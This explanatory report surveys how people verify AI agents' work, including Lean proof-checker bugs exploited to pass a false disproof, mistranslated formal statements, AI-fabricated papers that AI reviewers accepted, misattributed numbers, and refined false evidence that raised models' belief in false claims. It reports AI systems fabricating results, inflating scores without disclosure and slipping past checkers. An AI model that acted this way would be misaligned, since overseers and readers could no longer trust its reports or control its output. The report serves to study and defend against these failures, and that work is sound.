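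Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new types from existing ones, and some types take parameters. In "list of numbers", for example, "numbers" is the parameter. To process certain definitions, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. If the original type's contents didn't use a parameter, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Kumar's disproof had an invalid expression there. The part of Lean that reads ordinary files would have caught it, so the disproof used a program to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

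De Moura classes this as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory. Comparator could still accept the disproof, because it could have the right statement, the right definitions and only the standard axioms, and the kernel would make the same mistake when Comparator used it to recheck the proof.

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug to draw attention to his new company, whose product relies on Candle, a formally verified proof checker, so the incident doesn't show an agent deciding to cheat. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. The essay also records its author's bet that within a year a false proof will survive review by both people and AI. Whether one does depends largely on the proof's length. Trail of Bits notes that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million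 lines of Lean, and no person could read that much closely.

### Several independent kernels

Lean's developers encourage other people to write kernels, and they maintain a public site that hosts them. A Lean presentation from June 2026 explains that when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug that might otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts 1% of a cheating agent's attempts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only one attempt in 10,000.

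The Collatz disproof got past two kernels by combining a different bug in each, so the kernels did not have to fail on the same proof by chance. Nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel skipped. But when a proof extracted a field from a structured object, the old version of nanoda did not confirm the name of the object's type. Kumar's disproof placed such an expression in the skipped position. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before the Lean bug became known. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

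A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had translated that part of the official code. So kernels written by different people in different languages are not always independent.

More bugs followed in August. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) describe several, some of which OpenAI's internal models had found. The table shows how the other kernels coped with four of the summer's bugs:

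| Bug in Lean's official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped a parameter (Collatz) | An old version accepted the false proof through a bug of its own | Had the same bug |
| Gave different answers depending on the order of earlier comparisons | Rejected both known false proofs | Not reported |
| Misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected |
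| Corrupted its memory when a counter overflowed | Unaffected | Not reported |

Requiring the current versions of all three kernels to agree would probably have protected a receiver from all four bugs. Nanoda's current version covers the first, second and fourth, and lean4lean's covers the third. A majority vote would be weaker, since two of the three kernels accepted the false proof in the third case. But these are only the bugs that somebody found and reported. De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps if users keep both up to date, because the false disproof needed two separate bugs.

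A rule that every kernel must agree on a proof also needs to allow an "undecided" result when a check can't finish. SafeVerify once rejected two sound proofs only because it ran out of computing resources.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found bugs like Lean's in Isabelle, an older proof assistant, and in many others. AI models can now find them too. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find the bug of 22 July, and Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 when it found the text-extraction bug. Developers can fix the bugs that models report, but a model that is good at finding such bugs could also use one to pass a check.

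### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel verifies only the formal statement, so it can't catch mistranslations like those in the tests of EG-VAR. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every natural number below zero equals seven, because no natural number is below zero. Logicians call a theorem whose premises can never be met *vacuous*. One problem in an early version of the benchmark CombiBench was vacuous because its formal definitions made one of the premises impossible to satisfy.

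Lean's conventions also lead translators to write statements that look right but mean something else. Every operation in Lean must return a value, so dividing by zero gives zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives zero if both are natural numbers.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, many of which appear in several versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a program could certify that the problem was defective, for example by producing a counterexample or showing that its premises contradicted each other. About half of the 398 seem to be axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, so the total is a poor guide to how common such defects are elsewhere.

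Defects can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove. One model then solved three of the corrected versions and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. A translation that is weaker than the original claim favours the model. The AI system Aristotle "solved" Erdős problem 124 by proving a formal version that was easier than the question Erdős had asked. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

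In *OEIS Open*, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures according to SafeVerify. Adamczewski then ran the same submissions through Comparator, which rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect and accepted the two solutions that SafeVerify had not finished checking. This lowered the total to 144, a change of only 2%, but the rerun was not designed to measure how many statements had the right meaning. People had reviewed only the 44 conjectures that an earlier AI system had resolved, and found no mistranslations. Adamczewski expects that at least some of the others are mistranslated.

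Direct measurements of faithfulness have given worse results. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates results in theoretical computer science into Lean and reviews each translation against the original text. Nearly all of its statements for 143 problems compiled, but only about 57% to 62% were faithful. These problems involve many nested conditions, whereas the conjectures in *OEIS Open* mostly concern whole numbers and simple operations, which are easier to translate.

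The same gap appears when a proof concerns the outside world. In *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), agents learned the rules of an unfamiliar video game by playing it, wrote those rules in Lean, and tried to prove that nobody could win a level within a given number of actions. The researchers had set the limit just below the true minimum, so the conclusion was correct, and Lean's kernel accepted a proof in all six runs. Each proof also established a minimum number of actions under the learned rules, and in two runs that minimum was wrong for the real game. Those two proofs were valid, but the agent had misunderstood how the game worked, so its rules described a slightly different game. After the researchers told the agent that a win in fewer actions existed, it revised its rules and produced new proofs with the right minimum.

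Asking a model to compare each statement with its source helps only somewhat. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, looking for six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. It was much less reliable on translation errors, which require understanding what the Lean code means, than on missing conditions. A person working with a reviewer like this still has to examine most of the problems, though newer models may do better.

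### Many agents and one library of lemmas

A large proof rests on many smaller results, called *lemmas*, and one agent may build on a lemma that another stated and a third proved. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for this kind of work. Anyone with an AI agent can submit a theorem, a proof or a disproof. The platform stores statements separately from proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after it is published.

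An agent can also submit a *proof-sketch*, which proves a theorem on the assumption that certain lemmas hold. One project on the platform concerned the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about the connections between corners of a many-dimensional cube, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The sketch derives the theorem from three main lemmas and a smaller one. Lean confirms the derivation, and each unproved lemma becomes a separate task for other agents. The platform marks the theorem as proved only when all the lemmas are proved. Until then, the receiver knows only that the theorem follows from the lemmas.

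People check only a small part of this material. Each project has a core made up of its main theorem, the definitions behind it and a list of milestone lemmas. The person in charge must confirm each core statement individually, and a moderator reviews the project before it opens. Agents may then add any number of other lemmas without human review.

This division works because the damage an error does depends on where it is. If an agent adds a false lemma outside the core, no valid proof of it exists, and any sketch that depends on it stays unfinished. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing condition for the boundary case, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof. A lemma that is true but mistranslated can still support the main theorem, though it may mislead someone who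 later reuses it under its familiar name. A mistake in a core definition is the most serious, because it can change the meaning of the main theorem and everything built on it, and the kernel won't detect the change.

The platform uses a *read-back* to help people check the core without knowing Lean. A separate agent translates the Lean statement and its definitions into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source, and a person then compares the translation with the source. If the agent had seen the source, it might describe the intended theorem instead of the one in the code.

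One read-back in *Prove2Me* concerns another Erdős problem, number 390. The Lean statement is an equivalence between two conditions, each involving a finite set of numbers. The auditing agent points out that the statement does not require the two sets to be related, that either set may be empty, and that the theorem also covers the case where one of the variables is zero. These details are easy to miss in the code, and the person reading the read-back still has to decide whether they matter.

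The read-back therefore still requires a person's judgment but makes it easier. It can fail if the auditing agent misreads the Lean code, or if the person approves statements without reading them closely. Chen, Lu and colleagues report completed projects but don't say how many mistakes the read-back caught or missed. They cite a separate audit in which only about 43% of the statements a system had proved were faithful to the original, which may explain why they don't leave the core to automatic review.

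Turing Agent divides the work in a similar way but relies on a model to review meaning. It allows no changes to the main theorem after that review, and splits a goal into smaller claims only once Lean has confirmed that they imply the goal. Because checking every smaller claim would take too long, it reviews the meaning of one only when the agent working on it is unsure of a definition or condition. This won't catch a mistake that the agent is confident about.

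### What formal proof costs

Strict checkers take much longer than the lighter service from Xin and colleagues, which looks for `sorry`, extra axioms and altered statements but doesn't rerun the whole submission through the kernel. On 1,000 real requests, Comparator's median time was about 99 times the service's, and SafeVerify's was about ten times. The lighter check usually takes less than a second, which matters in training, where a developer may need to check thousands of proofs at every step.

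Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a proof could get past their service by inserting results that the kernel never checked, but they consider this rare in AI-written proofs. They may be right about ordinary use, but in training, a rare trick that earns a reward can quickly become common, as happened with LongCat. A sensible compromise would be to use the lighter check for most proofs, and Comparator for a regular sample and for any result that other agents will rely on.

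Writing a proof usually costs far more than checking it. In *OEIS Open*, the average cost of a resolved conjecture, excluding failed attempts, was $6 for GPT-5.5 and $10 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus left 345 conjectures unresolved, and if each of those attempts used its full $50 budget, the cost including failures was about $127 per resolved conjecture.

For longer works, Chen, Lu and colleagues compare projects on Prove2Me with an earlier one in which a single organisation ran a large number of agents:

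| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combinatorics textbook, single organisation | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms, Prove2Me | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Paper on matrix completion, Prove2Me | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Textbook on linear optimization, Prove2Me | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

The difference is much smaller than it looks. The $100,000 is an estimate at metered prices, while the Prove2Me figures are for flat-rate monthly subscriptions, which can buy far more computing per dollar. The Prove2Me projects also used newer models and covered different mathematics. None of the Prove2Me figures includes the time people spent checking the core statements, the part of the work agents can't yet take over.

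Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a valid argument but fail to formalize it in Lean, often because the argument uses standard results that Lean's mathematical library doesn't contain. The model would have to prove those results first, which can take more work than the new argument. In OpenAI's October 2026 collection of AI-generated mathematics, 22 of the 121 problems in theoretical computer science still lacked a complete Lean proof. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that Turing Agent has since completed three of the missing proofs, one of which needed about a hundred additional lemmas. An agent that accepted only formal proofs would have had to wait for Turing Agent's work before accepting those three results.

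## Invented evidence judged only by reading it

A receiver can rerun a test suite or recheck a formal proof, but it can often only read the prose, tables and figures that agents also offer as evidence. Research papers show how much a reviewer can judge by reading, because the same party writes both the claims and most of the evidence the reviewer sees. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), one AI agent wrote papers with invented results and other AI models reviewed them.

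### Fabricated papers and three AI reviewers

The writing agent ran on GPT-5. Given a topic in AI research, it made up data, made figures from it and wrote a complete paper without running any experiments. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then each filled in the same review form, and the average of their overall scores determined whether the panel accepted the paper.

To set a realistic threshold, Jiang and colleagues first had the panel score 200 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that accepted 31.7% of its submissions. A threshold of 7 came closest to reproducing that rate. They also used a threshold of 6.67, above which they estimated that a paper had at least a 50% chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

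The agent used five kinds of manipulation, separately and together. GPT-5 read the reviews and recorded whether any reviewer had raised a concern about the paper's integrity.

| Kind of manipulation | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | Any reviewer raised a concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraordinary gains over rival methods | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
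| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the threshold of 7, the panel accepted every kind of fabricated paper at least as often as the conference accepted real ones. It accepted papers with extraordinary gains most often, at about twice the conference's rate. Inventing a large gain takes no more work than inventing a small one, but the reviewers seem to have treated larger gains as larger achievements.

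Reviewers also accepted papers they had questioned. The model o3 raised most of the integrity concerns, but it still gave an acceptable score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the manipulation. For o4-mini, the share reached 100% in three of the table's six rows, but each of those figures is based on about five flagged papers or fewer.

A larger panel would not necessarily help. For M equally reliable and independent reviewers, Jiang and colleagues prove that

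P(wrong side of the threshold) ≤ exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ)).

γ is the distance between the paper's expected score and the threshold, σ² is the variance of one reviewer's score, and b − a is the width of the scoring scale. The bound falls quickly as M grows. However, "wrong" means different from what these reviewers would decide on average. If they would on average accept a fabricated paper, adding more of them makes acceptance more certain.

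### Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues tried two countermeasures on 100 papers, half of them real ICLR submissions and half fabricated, so guessing would be right half the time. One added a fabrication check to the ordinary review. The other replaced the review with the single question of whether the paper contained fabricated or unsupported material.

| Reviewer | Countermeasure | Fabricated papers caught | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
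| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Review and check | 0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

With 100 papers, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only o3's 67% is clearly better than chance. o3 flagged nearly half of the real papers to reach that score.

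Adding the check to the review raised the share of papers with an integrity concern from 57% to 86%, yet the acceptance rate at the threshold of 7 also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers that deserved acceptance, but the warnings had little influence on the scores. Jiang and colleagues recommend blocking any flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. Because of o3's false alarms, this would also hold back many sound papers.

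Models can also recognise misconduct and still help with it. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, gave eight models requests for help with research misconduct. When asked directly, the models identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct, but they refused only about a third of them when told to do the work. Telling the models to assess each request before responding raised refusals across all kinds of misconduct requests from 58% to 87%. A similar instruction helped the paper reviewers much less, probably because a request for misconduct usually reveals what is wrong with it, while a well-made fabricated paper may not.

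The main limit of the BadScientist experiment is that its reviewers, by design, could not run code or see data, as in much ordinary peer review. If invented numbers agree with each other and look plausible, even a perfect reader may have nothing to detect. The experiment also had no human reviewers for comparison. The writing agent never saw its reviews, and one that revised its papers in response might do better.

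The reviewing models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better than o3 and GPT-4.1, since detection rates vary widely between models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of twelve review systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected. But an error planted in a real paper often conflicts with something else in it, which gives a reader more clues than a wholly invented paper does.

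### Giving the reviewer code, logs and data

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured what a reviewer gains from seeing a project's code and logs as well as its paper. They used two automated systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, to carry out research and write it up. A model then audited the projects for four kinds of flaw, once with only the paper and once with the code and logs too. For each flaw, half of 200 projects contained it.

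| Flaw | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choosing misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **All four** | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. The extra material raised the share of flaws it caught from 47% to 78% and lowered its false alarm rate from 44% to 30%.

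One of their experiments shows why the code helps. The researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples in a dataset they gave both systems, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs, it had used only part of the dataset or generated its own data, and its papers did not always disclose this. Someone reading the code can see which data the program loaded, even when the paper leaves this out.

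The comparison used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and covered flawed methods, not invented results. The researchers planted some of the flaws and altered the logs to match them. A deceptive sender could instead alter the logs to match a false paper.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested that harder case. In 49 reports, the numbers in the report, results file and run log did not all match, and a program that compared them flagged all 49. In another 25, the numbers matched but the result was wrong, and the program flagged none. A model auditor from a different company than the model that produced the work flagged 23 of these 25 and correctly explained the fault in 21. This is much better than o3's result, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

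Raw data helped in a similar way. Of 140 faulty data items, a program based on the data's documentation flagged 92, the model auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The auditor also flagged 2.9% of the sound items. It raised far more false alarms on scientific code. Even after Dong reworded the task to clarify which step the auditor should judge, 36% of the correct programs drew an objection from the auditor in at least one of eight readings.

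Other recent studies also find that auditors with access to a run's records are useful but fallible:

- In *ReproBridge* (2026), two human reviewers checked 818 outcomes from agents rerunning published experiments and found 39 invalid. An auditor based on Codex had caught 31 of these, and one based on Claude had caught 24. In one case, the reported running times were in the expected range, and only the record of the run revealed that the agent had substituted something else.
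- *RECLAIM* (2026) describes an auditor that treats an agent's final report as a set of unverified claims and reads the logs and saved outputs. Its verdicts on whether the agent had reproduced a result agreed with those of human graders at an F1 of 0.82.
- *FactReview* (2026) describes a review aid that searches the literature and runs a paper's code. With its reports, reviewers found an average of 9.4 issues per paper instead of 5.6, although the study does not show how much of the gain came from running the code.

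In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who judged AI reviews of papers from Nature journals saw the same advantage. One credited an AI reviewer with finding a bias in the code that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone".

Supplying more material carries its own risk if the checker also has the answer it is meant to verify. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that agents trying to reproduce social science results sometimes returned the original study's numbers when missing files made reproduction impossible. A receiver would then see two sources agreeing when there was only one. *RECLAIM*'s auditor gives such a run a score of zero.

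### Real numbers in the wrong place

An unsupported number in an AI-written paper need not be invented. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Unlike the BadScientist agent, these agents ran experiments, and all their files are public. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

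Annotators tried to trace 211 reported results from a sample of the papers to the agents' files. They found the right source for 158. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were missing. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed like those 47. In one paper, the agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but the score came from the baseline it was trying to beat. In another, the agent reported a running time of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier of 1.57.

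An agent may produce either kind of number honestly or dishonestly. A missing number may come from a calculation that the agent never saved, and the agent may move a good score from the baseline to its own method by accident or on purpose. But the distinction matters when designing a check, because a misattributed number does appear in the agent's files. A program that only looks for the number there will miss nearly all misattributions. It will also miss many inventions, because large files contain so many numbers that an invented one can match by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% still matched a value somewhere in the files.

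Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares labels. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words that label a matching value in the files, the score for that match is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

The score rises as the two sets share more words. The checker then repeats the search for up to ten decoys, which are numbers slightly different from the original. It certifies the original number only if that number's best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, so the checker certified the number. A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 values, but the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

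| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 50 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 reads the best matches | 95% | 19 of 53 |
| Checker with labels and decoys | 49% | 7 of 53 |

The checker made the fewest false accepts but certified only half of the supported numbers. Of the 126 numbers it did not certify, 80 were supported, so its negative verdict has to count as an abstention. The two methods work better together. Among numbers the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were supported.

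The benchmark's judge rated papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly on integrity as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge made only two or three checks of the numbers in each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus reports its headline numbers correctly and the rest less reliably, but they have not tested this.

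Results also differed between judges. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers in a sample of 30 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed six.

*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more active check, in which a coding agent takes a paper and its code, lists the numerical results and figure labels as separate claims, inspects the code and runs it. Each claim then gets one of six verdicts, which cover fabricated, reproducible and unverifiable results. Human judges agreed with 98.6% of FabScore's findings of fabrication, but this precision figure does not measure how many fabrications it missed.

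However, FabScore defines fabrication broadly, to include any mismatch between the method in the paper and the code, or between the reported results and those from running the code. Many of the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found would probably qualify. A FabScore verdict can therefore show that a result lacks support without showing that the agent made it up. The team applied FabScore to 144 papers, some of them from FARS, an automated research system. *FARS* (2026) reports that a separate integrity audit flagged problems in 39 of 140 papers from that system.

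A writing system can also prevent misattribution by recording where each number comes from. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 agents in which every number has a short program that recalculates it from the raw results. The system reruns these programs whenever an agent edits the text. Two people audited five finished papers, two from this team and three from a single agent without these checks. The numbers were almost always right in both groups, so the audit does not show that the programs made them more accurate.

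The remaining errors were claims broader than the evidence, such as a conclusion about "linear classifiers" from a study that had tested only one kind. The team's auditor had approved such sentences because each was linked to a claim that the data supported. Nguyen and Bagci then required the agents to list what the study had not tested. On the same papers, the auditor caught four of the five overbroad sentences, up from three.

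### Refined evidence for false claims

Invented evidence can also mislead models outside research. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built MisBelief, a test that measures how much a model's belief in a false claim rises when someone supplies evidence for it. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims. The easy ones plainly contradict known facts, while the hard ones stay close to the article but distort its conclusion.

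GPT-4.1 then produced the evidence in three roles. A planner drafted several supporting items, a reviewer looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a refiner rewrote the items to remove those conflicts while still supporting the false claim. The reviewer and refiner repeated these steps for several rounds. Human experts judged 89.5% of a sample of the results credible.

Each tested model rated its belief from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives the average ratings for hard claims. In the last column, the evidence came with a warning from GPT-4.1 about its intent.

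| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | After three rounds | With a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 |
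| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 | not reported |

Wan and colleagues report an average rise in belief of 93.0% across all models. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0, but the ratings changed a lot. Every model leaned towards disbelief without evidence and towards belief after three rounds of refinement. A single refined item produced most of this change in GPT-5.

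In 800 requests for advice, the evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's, often replacing cautious ones with riskier ones.

Invented evidence swayed Qwen-Turbo more when reasoning was on. Its rating for hard claims rose by 2.02 points, compared with 1.27 with reasoning off. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model tries harder to build a coherent account from whatever it receives. This result comes from only one model, and others may behave differently.

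Some increase in belief is reasonable, because a reader who cannot check a credible report should usually give it some weight, and the human experts also found these reports credible. The test does not show what the models would have done if they could have searched for the original articles.

Another model wrote the warning, reading the evidence before the receiving model did and describing the deceptive intent behind it. Warnings from GPT-4.1 reduced belief by an average of 31.8%. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B reduced it by only 11.0%. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have made the deception easier for it to recognise. Even with GPT-4.1's warnings, belief in hard claims stayed higher than it was without evidence.

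Wan and colleagues argue that intent is easier to detect than falsehood, because GPT-5 classified about 99% of the evidence as supporting its claim. But honest evidence supports its claim too, so this does not show that a model can tell deceptive evidence from honest. The reported reductions also cover only false claims, so a warning that made models discount all evidence equally would score just as well.

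### When support makes a false claim more persuasive

Evidence should change a receiver's mind only if it accompanies true claims more often than false ones. In Bayesian terms,

odds after = odds before × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false).

Suppose 60% of an agent's claims are true. If 90% of its true claims and 10% of its false ones come with detailed, coherent support, a supported claim is about 93% likely to be true. But a language model can write such support for a false claim almost as easily as for a true one. If 90% of the false claims also come with support, a supported claim is only 60% likely to be true. A receiver that still treats detail as a sign of honest work will be 93% confident in claims of which 40% are false. It would have been better off with no evidence, because it would then have been 60% confident, which matches how often the claims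 are true.

MisBelief is the clearest test of this because it compares the same false claims with and without support. Refined evidence made the claims much more persuasive, but first drafts did not. For hard claims, first drafts lowered belief slightly in three of the table's seven rows and raised it slightly in the other four. So to persuade these models, evidence also has to avoid conflicting with their existing knowledge. A single round of revision by GPT-4.1 was enough to meet that condition, raising GPT-5's rating from 1.72 to 3.57.

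BadScientist does not include a bare version of its papers for comparison. Its results fit the same explanation, since papers with elaborate invented statistics did better than those with selective comparisons, but the papers also differed in other ways. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a method for detecting invented tables. The method's designers placed such tables in complete papers because they reasoned that a table looks more scientific when the surrounding text supplies a task, familiar measures and an explanation, but they did not measure this effect.

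*Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with and without invented evidence in their input. The evidence supported misleading views and had signs of authority, such as statistics and case studies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went from mostly opposing these views to mostly supporting them. Newer models with separate safety filters resisted better, but not completely. But the input also instructed the models to adopt the views, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the evidence. MisBelief had no such instruction, so it is better evidence that invented support itself persuades models.

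A sender that learns which evidence gets accepted has a reason to produce more of it. The reviewers in BadScientist accepted 67% of papers claiming extraordinary gains at the stricter threshold, above the 51% at which forgery became worthwhile in the forging model's numerical example. Asking for longer papers, more statistics or more references would do little to change this, because an agent can invent those too, just as some agents invent web addresses.

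Asking for code helps only if the receiver reads or runs it. In Dong's 25 consistent fabrications, the report, results file and log agreed, so a program that compared them could not tell these cases from honest work. Dong established the true results by rerunning the code. To pass that check, a sender would need code that produces the false result, and a reviewer could then read the code to find out why.

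## Debaters limited to checked quotations and given facts

Even an agent that never invents evidence can choose which true facts to report. In a long document, it can often quote genuine passages that seem to support a false claim and omit the one that refutes it. One proposed remedy is *debate*, in which two agents argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each agent then has a reason to supply what the other left out.

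### Quotations that a program has checked

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the whole story and argued for different answers, one of which was correct. The judge, either a person or another model, saw the debate but not the story. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

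The debaters marked any words they quoted from the story. A program checked whether each quotation matched the text exactly, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

This check shows only that the words appear in the story. A quotation would pass even if it stopped just before a "but" or repeated a character's lie. The check also doesn't cover what the debater says the quotation means. Competitive debaters in American schools use a similar format called a "card", which Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) describe in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*. A card has a direct quotation, a full citation and a "tag", a short claim that the quotation is meant to support. A program can check the quotation, but someone has to read it to judge whether it supports the tag. Five debate coaches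 rated how faithfully tags summarised their quotations. The AI system's tags averaged 4.81 out of 5 and those written by people averaged 4.05, but the coaches rated only a few arguments of each kind.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge didn't know when. The results are from 2024, and the model that argued, GPT-4-Turbo, is long out of date.

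| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judge correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story itself was correct 92.5% of the time.

In a separate test, the researchers varied what the experts could send to a model judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because experts defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was more accurate with arguments and quotations together, and most accurate with quotations alone. The experts' own words therefore helped the wrong side on balance. The test measures the effect of quotations but not of checking them, because every version with quotations included the verified label. Model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

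Khan and colleagues then made the experts more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made model judges less accurate when they heard from a single consultant, but more accurate in debates, because debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. This is some of the best evidence that persuasive skill can help a judge when experts have to argue against an opponent.

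### How two true quotations can mislead

A short detective story, *The Diamond Necklace*, shows how selection works. During a dinner party, someone steals a necklace that the host, Eleanor, has left on her bed. Suppose an agent wants to show that one of her guests, Colonel Barrow, slipped it into his coat pocket. It could offer two quotations:

- The colonel's suit had "unfashionably large coat pockets".
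- He "excused himself from the group to visit the hall restroom", from which the necklace was visible.

Both quotations would pass the check, and together they suggest that the colonel had a chance to take the necklace and somewhere to put it. But the story also mentions that when he arrived, Eleanor "took his coat and put it in the same closet" as another guest's jacket. He was not wearing the coat with the pockets when he left the room, so the claim is false.

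An opponent with the story can quote the sentence about the closet, and the program will verify that quotation too. The accuser can reply that the closet was next to the restroom, so the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his hanging coat. In the story's solution, Eleanor considers this but dismisses it because the colonel was too clumsy to do it unnoticed. The real thief was Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet. The missing quotation disproves the original accusation, but the judge may need further evidence to rule out a revised one.

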